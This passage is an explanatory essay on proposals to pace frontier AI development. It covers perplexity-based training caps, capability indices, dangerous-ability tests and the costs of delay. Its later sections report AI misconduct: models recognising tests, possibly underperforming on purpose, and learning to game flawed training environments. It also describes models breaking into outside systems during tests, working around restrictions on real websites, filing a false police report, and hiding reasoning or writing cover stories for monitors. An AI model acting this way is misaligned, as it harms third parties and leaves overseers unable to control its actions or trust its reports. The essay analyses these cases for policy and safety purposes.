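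He proposes a common limit for the industry. Developers would agree on a first level, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to exceed it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which he says is getting weaker. Later limits would be set the same way. Altman and Brockman's proposed thresholds would use the same measure.

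Pachocki expects surprises at 0.70 but does not say that the first limit should be set there. Several of his colleagues said soon afterwards that OpenAI was not making a specific proposal. The milestone needs its own measurement, because someone would have to decide whether the new monitor works on models more capable than any it has been tried on.

Log-perplexity has advantages over a count of operations. The score changes whenever a better method makes a model predict text more accurately, even if the developer used little compute. It also summarises a broad range of skills in one number, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But the score doesn't show which abilities a model has. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, observed that nobody had predicted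 which capabilities would appear at which scores.

### How fast the score is falling

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found in OpenAI's data that the log-perplexity of the company's released models began falling about seven times as fast after February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of models released since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and by about 0.156 a year on the second.

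The difference between the recent and earlier rates matters to anyone setting a limit. OpenAI has an unreleased model from November that scores 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, those scores would take about seventeen and twenty-eight months.

METR was cautious about the new rate. Its estimates of the acceleration range from about four to ten times, as 机器之心 reports, and a broad index of benchmark scores did not speed up as much. The test sample is also small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, partly because the sample is code and recent models train on more code. thezvi doubts this but says that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the scores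 for the change.

Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years' worth of ordinary research at once. On this account, the fall should slow once the backlog is used up. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation.

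OpenAI's backlog cannot fully explain the acceleration, because Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. It fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, if one counts an internal model. This acceleration is smaller than OpenAI's and is based on only a few models.

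### Comparing scores between companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two loss curves. Anthropic's losses of around 0.23 and OpenAI's of around 0.75 therefore do not show that Anthropic is ahead.

Tokenizers cause part of the difference. Suppose one company's tokenizer splits a text of 1,000 bytes (roughly 1,000 English letters) into 250 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.80 per token. Another company's tokenizer splits the same text into 320 tokens, and its model averages 0.625. Both models have a total loss of 200 (250 × 0.80 and 320 × 0.625), so they predicted the text equally well. Yet a minimum allowed loss of 0.70 per token would stop the second company and let the first continue.

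A limit counted in tokens would be a problem for an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. A company could also move further from the limit by switching to longer tokens, without making its model less capable.

Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes this problem. In the example, both models score 0.2 per byte. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes an equivalent correction, which multiplies each model's log-perplexity by its number of tokens and divides by a common token count. A small error remains because the usual calculation leaves out the probability a model gives to other ways of splitting the same words.

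Scores per byte would be comparable only if every company used the same text, and OpenAI could hardly share its private code with competitors. An outside body would have to choose a sample, keep it secret and run the test. It should also mix several kinds of text, so that a company that trains heavily on code doesn't look more capable than it is. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that this works fairly well. Scores for open-weight models agreed closely across three mixtures of web text, code and other material, but less closely across individual datasets.

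Under a cap on log-perplexity, keeping the test sample secret would matter because a company that knew the sample might try to make its model worse at that kind of text. Benchmark makers usually worry that a model has memorised the answers and will score too well, but here a company would have no motive to memorise the sample, since a good score would bring it closer to the limit.

### Models alike in loss and unlike in ability

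Kaplan agrees that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool and that companies should share it, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit. His main evidence compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 give the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own scale | Capability index |
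|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came almost entirely after pretraining, mostly from large-scale reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. A cap at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that a low loss can show that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss cannot show that it is weak. This is a problem for a capability limit, which has to rule out greater ability. OpenAI's longer record supports this conclusion, since thezvi points out that the company's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

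Ivanov, at the research group Aether, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its tokenizer-corrected log-perplexity. Among models with equal log-perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap (95% interval 35% to 75%).

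Ivanov infers that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress if closed models behave in the same way, which he cautions they may not. The 52% also comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would put more money and staff into everything else, and progress at fixed log-perplexity would probably speed up. Some supporters of pacing might be content with half speed, but they should not expect a cap on pretraining loss to stop capability from improving.

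Perplexity can also mislead even before reinforcement learning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that it does not always favour the more accurate model. For example, suppose two models predict ten tokens, each with two possible values. The first gives the correct value a probability of 0.51 every time, so its best guess is always right, and its log-perplexity is 0.67. The second gives the correct value a probability of 0.9 nine times and 0.1 once. It gets one token wrong but has a better (lower) log-perplexity of 0.33, because it was more confident when it was right. Such effects may well average out at the scale of a frontier model, but this is not guaranteed.

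### Making the number worse on purpose

A company under a cap would want a higher loss, and Kaplan thinks it could get one with almost no downside. 机器之心 lists several of his examples. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) near the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or use a method such as text diffusion, which does not predict one token after another. It could also let the format of the test text drift from the format used in training. Each change could raise the measured loss without weakening the model that reinforcement learning produces.

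A developer has many technical choices to make, and a cap would give even an honest developer a reason to prefer those that raise the loss. Customers buy the finished product and never see the pretraining score. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but can be arbitrarily capable in every other way.

In an exchange below his post, Davidmanheim takes the milder view that log-perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, although a company could easily sabotage its score on a known dataset. Testing on a secret sample and letting evaluators inspect the training code would help against the cruder tricks, but a choice of learning rate that the company could defend on engineering grounds would be much harder to challenge.

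### Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's most serious warning is that companies would respond to an effective cap on pretraining by applying far more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper pretrained models, or by moving ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage under another name. He thinks heavy reinforcement learning is the more dangerous route. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to score a model, and a flaw in even one can teach the model to raise its score without doing the task. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports him as saying that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

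Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four models post-trained at about the same time. Misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He interprets this to mean that a stronger pretrained model better understands what alignment training is meant to teach.

He rightly calls this evidence preliminary. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2, which behaved best, was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. The audit therefore cannot show whether a model behaves well in general or only when it suspects a test.

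Pachocki worries about the opposite route, because better pretraining lets models solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this and OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan answers that better pretraining also produces better monitors. A cap on loss would slow the danger Pachocki describes and probably speed up the one Kaplan describes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparison that would settle which is worse.

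Much of this criticism applies to a limit based only on loss. Pachocki's proposal mentions "perplexity and other measurements", so he could accept Kaplan's objections and add a measure of finished models. The question would then be whether finished models are any easier to measure.

### Benchmarks and combined indices

A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of tasks, and it captures the effects of reinforcement learning that pretraining loss misses. But once the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer tell them apart or show what they are unable to do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that this matters for safety because companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities, and therefore its risks, are below some level. A saturated test cannot establish that. The post suggests testing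 models on unsolved problems, whose answers they cannot have memorised. However, failing to solve a famous open problem is weak evidence that a model could not break into a hospital's network.

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to get round saturation by combining benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then:

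score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne explains that the method can place a model that has taken only some of the tests. Researchers can therefore add harder benchmarks as the easy ones stop distinguishing between models.

The formula also shows why they have to. Suppose a is 0.1. A model whose ability matches the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one ten points better scores 73%. But a model 40 points above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and one 50 points above it scores 99.3%. The same ten-point gain in ability now raises the score by only 1.1 percentage points, a difference that a few mislabelled questions could hide. A regulator who relied on the index would need a steady supply of tests that the best models still fail.

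The index has no natural unit either. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. A ceiling only requires the index to rank models correctly, but a rule that allowed companies ten points of improvement a year would also require ten points to mean the same thing every year.

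Existing measures give different dates for when progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster almost two years later. On 5 December METR suggested that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) states that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

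Kaplan prefers an index of this kind to a cap on loss because he thinks companies would find it harder to cheat. To make a model look less capable, a company would have to make the product worse and lose customers, or lie, which auditors could detect. This argument is persuasive for models on sale but weaker for internal models, which have no customers and are the most likely to help build their successors. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, so a limit that relied on the market to prevent cheating would work least well on the most capable model.

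### Tests for dangerous abilities

A regulator could test for the particular skills that worry people instead of general ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one method in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Testers ask novices to safely simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. This measure is much closer to the actual danger than a count of operations or an average over tokens.

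Testing a model's capability by trial with novices is also slow and imprecise. Suppose 12 of 40 novices succeed with Tern's help and 8 of 40 succeed without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to 29 points. Tern might be useless to an attacker, or it might more than double the success rate. A larger trial would give a clearer answer, but its organisers would have to recruit hundreds of novices to test each new model for each danger on the list.

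A test measures only what testers managed to get out of a model. Getting the best performance, which researchers call elicitation, takes work on prompts, software tools and the scaffold, the program that lets the model act in steps. This effort makes so much difference that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of programming, hacking and AI research. When Anthropic compared its own models with OpenAI's, it tested Claude in the best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the 3-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect the set-up.

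A capability limit would tempt companies to leave elicitation incomplete. A company that wanted to pass could stop looking for a better prompt, and nobody could easily prove that it should have kept going. Users often find better ways to run a model after its release, when the regulator has already approved it.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review found deliberate underperformance unlikely and caught many cases of cheating. Reviewing the reasoning was a sensible check, but it depended on people or other models being able to read that reasoning. Pachocki expects this check to weaken,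 and models to recognise tests more often, in the same range where he expects new capabilities. The tests may therefore become less reliable when a limit starts to depend on them.

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role policymakers expect. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. Many commitments of this kind promise certain safeguards if a model reaches a given ability, so they depend on tests that measure that ability accurately.

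### Measuring the research process, and combining the measures

People who worry mainly about AI that builds AI could measure that directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures would show a company speeding up even if each of its models stayed under a capability limit. One difficulty, which bans on recursive self-improvement share, is deciding what counts as research and how to credit a result that a person suggested and a model worked out.

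Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add an index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the numbers.

Combining measures can catch models that a single measure would miss, but only if the rule specifies what happens when the measures disagree. Suppose regulators had set one limit at a loss of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale and another at 145 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 would have crossed only the first limit and o3 only the second. A rule that stopped any model crossing either limit would have stopped both, including the weaker one. If a model had to cross both limits, the rule would have stopped neither, and a company could have avoided it indefinitely by making its pretraining loss worse.

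## Whether slowing down makes development safer

Even if regulators found a good enough measure, a limit that held the frontier back by a year would reduce risk only if people used the year well, for example by studying existing models, repairing software or writing rules. Less careful developers could use the same year to catch up.

### What people could do with the time

The basic case for delay is that safety research is slow. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that at each stage people need enough time to make sure the next stage's AIs won't destroy humanity. He thinks AI systems can help a lot with this research, since human researchers are scarce, but how long those systems have to work on it still matters. He writes that opponents of restraint who admit survival might sometimes require it are in effect planning to die in those cases.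 This criticism is unfair to opponents who think restraint would fail, and Carlsmith himself says the hard questions are about whether it can work in practice.

Slowing down could also improve oversight. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, even in safety tests, so staff may struggle to check the AI overseers. Researchers need time to learn how to check them, and may have to start again when a new generation of models arrives.

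Institutions outside the companies are slower still. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) points out that a bill can take longer to pass than a generation of models lasts. He also worries that defenders will still be dealing with the flaws exposed by one closed model when an open-weight equivalent arrives. According to Bengio and colleagues, new models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, so a delay that applied only to closed developers would give defenders less time than it seemed to.

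Delay can also increase risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could push development into military programmes with less outside scrutiny. A pause also prolongs exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could reduce, including the misuse of models that already exist.

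### A simple model of delay

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if developers go ahead now, and each year of delay removes a quarter of the remaining risk. Suppose also that a year's delay does as much harm, through lost benefits and new dangers, as a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of catastrophe.

| Year of delay | Risk at the end of the year (%) | Risk removed (points) | Gain after the cost of delay (points) |
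|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 11.25 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 8.44 | 2.81 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 6.33 | 2.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 4.75 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 3.56 | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 2.67 | 0.89 | −0.11 |

Suppose the risk starts at 20 points and each year of delay does one point of harm. In one case, risk falls quickly enough that delay is worthwhile for six years, with about four-fifths of the total gain in the first three. In the other, each year removes only a twentieth of the remaining risk, so the first year only offsets the harm of waiting and every later year is a net loss. The cases differ only in how fast risk falls, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

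Some supporters of limits also disagree about how much extra time would reduce the risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could reduce it greatly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that getting the risk very low would take many years. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work. In a model where each year removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, cutting the risk from 20% to 1% takes about two years if that share is three-quarters, ten years if it is a quarter, and 58 years if it is a twentieth.

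How long to delay also depends on how much harm delay does. If a year's delay is only as bad as a tenth of a percentage point of risk, delay is worthwhile for 14 years when risk falls by a quarter each year, and for 45 years when it falls by a twentieth. Slow progress on safety is therefore an argument against waiting only if waiting does a lot of harm. Somebody who cares mainly about future generations will probably think the harm is small, while somebody with a fatal illness that AI might cure will not.

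### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom's paper estimates the harm of delaying superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive now. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

In his simplest comparison, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine lowers everybody's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies at once. Launching now is better than never launching as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance of failure, and this holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

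Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. The launch date that gives people the longest expected lives is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), and m₁ is the yearly death rate after success (1/1,400). Risk falls at rate r = −ln(1 − g), where g is the share of the risk that a year of safety work removes. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

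With a risk of 20% that falls by a quarter each year, the best delay under the formula is 3.3 years. The table above gave six years because it counted each year of delay as a loss of one point. Bostrom in effect counts it as a little over two, since one person in 40 dies each year and loses the chance of a very long life. If the risk falls by less than about 9% a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately. Very fast progress also shortens the wait. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the best delay is about 15 months, because researchers have removed most of the risk by then.

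Bostrom's more elaborate model assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability in all areas, because researchers can then study the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and very little progress after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reaching AGI quickly, then waiting some months or a few years before full deployment.

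When he adds safety tests, a fixed launch date is replaced by a policy of launching if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. He assumes, however, that the tests are crude and can usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

The plan depends heavily on that burst of progress, which nobody has observed in these systems. If models recognise tests and reveal less of their reasoning, researchers could learn slowly even with the finished system to study. Bostrom acknowledges that the paper does not by itself support any policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

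In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so he is one of the existing people whose interests the paper counts, and he doubts he will reach 65 if the race continues. The two disagree partly because Bostrom assumes a planner who picks the best date and uses every year of delay for safety, while Häggström is judging an industry that has so far done neither.

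Bostrom also concedes that advances in ordinary medicine could justify a longer delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, since most of them would live to see it. He thinks such a quick breakthrough is unlikely but does not give a probability.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier and simpler model, takes the viewpoint of humanity as a whole. It weighs the risk of launching AGI against the other dangers that could end civilisation while people wait. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the launch risk faster than those dangers accumulate. Binder was surprised how easily launching at a risk of a few percent could be rational, even from humanity's viewpoint. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept still larger risks, so giving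 them better safety techniques might simply lead them to launch sooner.

### Whether safety is keeping up

In the table, capability stays fixed while safety research continues. In 2026 both advanced, and Anthropic's own risk assessment got worse. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company's second risk report, covering February to July, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a gap in a safety classifier that it had failed to notice for eleven months.

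METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was indeed low. The reviewers' main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

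This supports delay more than the "low" rating suggests. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, that reassurance will no longer hold when they get stronger. However, METR's review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist undetected. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

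METR assessed AI-driven research separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of this evidence.

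Anthropic's disclosures about its own accidents are more concrete. On 30 July the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth on 9 September. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

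The search for these cases shows how hard monitoring has become. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The review found nothing else as serious. No human team could read that many transcripts, so the check depended on a model from the same family as those under investigation.

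On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported on one case, a false report to a police website in July that took two months to come to light.

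Supporters of delay can argue that companies are building models faster than they can supervise them. Opponents can answer that the network mistake was ordinary carelessness. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. A company can disconnect a test from the internet without the whole industry slowing down. The models' behavior once connected is harder to fix, and more research time might help with that.

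The most alarming account, and the hardest to check, is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written cover stories for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

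Mills says "many employees" hold these doubts but gives no number, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Still, METR based its reassurance mainly on the limits of the models available in July. If Mills's sources are right about newer models, that reassurance may already be out of date.

OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In response to the idea of reserving the strongest models for internal use, Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That seems right, since Anthropic's own incidents happened during testing.

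We can't tell from this evidence how much risk a year of delay would remove. The evidence suggests that safety is not clearly keeping up when development runs at full speed, which is a reason to try slowing down, but researchers might not make much progress in the extra year.

### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

In September 2023, Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe. Belrose argued that safety research would get worse because researchers would have to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. Unused resources would build up, making a sudden jump in capability more likely once the pause ended. Research would also move underground or to countries with looser rules.

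Her point about research has held up well for the pause proposed in 2023, which would have come before the reasoning models that made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. Her objection to a pause now would grow stronger over time, because researchers would have plenty to study in the first year but by the fifth may have learned most of what they can from existing models. It therefore counts more against Lifland's many years than against Amodei's one or two.

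The effect on safety also depends on how a limit treats safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes requiring companies to move computing power away from improving capabilities. In its example, the share for capabilities work falls from 64% to 19%, the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%, and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Safety researchers would wait longer for a stronger model but have almost three times the computing power to study existing models.

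How much research would move elsewhere during a slowdown depends on how much other developers rely on the leaders. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (train their own models on) and fewer advanced methods to steal. If so, the leaders would lose less ground, but they would still lose some, because a rival that can make its own discoveries would keep advancing.

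### What would build up during a slowdown

Belrose's second point is that chips, algorithms or data can accumulate during a slowdown and allow a sudden jump afterwards. This is usually called an overhang. Suppose regulators forbid any training run larger than Tern's for two years, while researchers keep making their methods about six times as efficient each year, as they have recently. When the ban ends, a run of Tern's size would produce a model that would take 36 times as many operations to train with today's methods. If companies also had four times as many chips by then, they could train a model that would take 144 times as many.

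The calculation is an overestimate, because researchers develop methods partly by training large models, so the ban would slow them down. The overhang would let developers catch up towards the level they would have reached without a ban, but not pass it. The added danger is that they would catch up suddenly. Bostrom notes that the world would have missed the chance to learn from the weaker systems in between.

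How much builds up depends on what the limit restricts:

| Limit | Chips | Algorithms | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on the size of each training run | Companies keep buying them for customers and smaller runs | Research continues, with more reason to seek efficiency | Collection continues |
| A cap on the share of compute used for capability research | Many serve customers but could return to research when the cap ends | Progress slows because researchers run fewer experiments | More customers produce more records of use |
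| A 60-day wait before a new model may assist research | Hardly any accumulate | Researchers continue with the previous model | Hardly any accumulates |
| A halt to frontier training and research, with chip production left alone | Many accumulate if companies expect the halt to end | Little accumulates if inspectors can stop the research | Collection continues |

Chips are the easiest of the three to see and count, and a government could restrict their production as part of a long pause. Owners could switch chips from serving customers to training soon after a cap ended, so Larsen and Dean's plan would let computing power for training accumulate even with every chip in use.

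Carlsmith argues that governments would find research on algorithms much harder to monitor or prevent than access to compute, so any computing power that escapes a limit becomes more powerful as methods improve. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until people can build dangerous models on consumer hardware, when nobody could enforce a limit.

Data is probably the smallest concern, since the world's stock of useful text grows slowly compared with the trillions of tokens developers already have. But companies could design thousands of reinforcement learning tasks during a pause and use them all when it ended.

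A regulator could reduce the jump by raising the limit in steps. After the two-year ban, for example, companies might have to train and test a model only moderately stronger than Tern before building a larger one. The regulator would have to resist pressure from companies eager to use everything they had stored up. Rules on training content avoid most of this problem because they let general capability keep growing.

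The simple model can include overhang as another harm from delay. If the jump at the end of a pause added two points of risk for each year paused, the harm from each year of delay would rise from one point to three, and delay would be worthwhile for two years instead of six. A large overhang would therefore shorten the best pause without ruling one out.

### Pausing and pacing

Leicht opposes a pause but expects some form of pacing. In March 2026, he called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. According to the reply *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, he argued that AI development was going fairly well, with little unused compute, several competing developers, and liberal democracies in control of the supply chain. He argued that those advantages might be lost if development stopped and then restarted.

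The reply objects that Leicht treats a pause as a new draw from a fixed set of possible futures. On that view, a pause is a bad bet if current conditions are better than average. But people who want a pause expect to use the time to improve the odds, through safety research or better institutions. Leicht's argument works only if they would make little progress, or if the good conditions would disappear faster than safety improved.

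In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, published in November, Leicht contrasts halting development with speeding it up or slowing it down depending on how well security and society are coping. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a blunter version from Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

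Leicht even thinks pacing could suit people who want fast progress. If AI advances faster than any institution can keep up with, he expects frightened politicians to shut down a laboratory or two, ban new models or nearly nationalise the industry. A moderate speed limit might spare companies those measures. He admits, though, that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it.

He would combine three methods in sequence: input limits, safety gates (standards that developers must meet before going further) and speed limits. Larsen and Dean's plan is an input limit, a type Leicht thinks is fairly easy to game. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the share of compute for capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself at a runaway pace) by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover,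 and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

The distinction between pausing and pacing is useful but not sharp. A gate that no developer can pass is a pause, and so is a speed limit of zero. Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model, by at least six weeks according to Parekh, is a pause in one company's largest training run, although Amodei presents it as pacing. In the simple model, a six-week delay would reduce risk by about two-thirds of a percentage point, which is worthwhile if the downsides of delay are as small as the model assumes.

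Lifland would first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The advantage of Leicht's order is that a government could begin with mild measures and tighten them as evidence came in. But the government would have to notice in time that it should slow down further, and in 2026 a leading company took seven months to discover that its own model had broken into someone else's systems.

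## What controlling training content does to a model

Rules on training content are useful only if including or leaving out material reliably changes the finished model. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by training models that differ almost only in their training content. They found that a developer can keep most knowledge of a field out of a small model with little loss of its other knowledge. At the sizes they tested, though, anyone with a copy of the model and the missing material could put the knowledge back for less than a hundred dollars.

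### How a filter works

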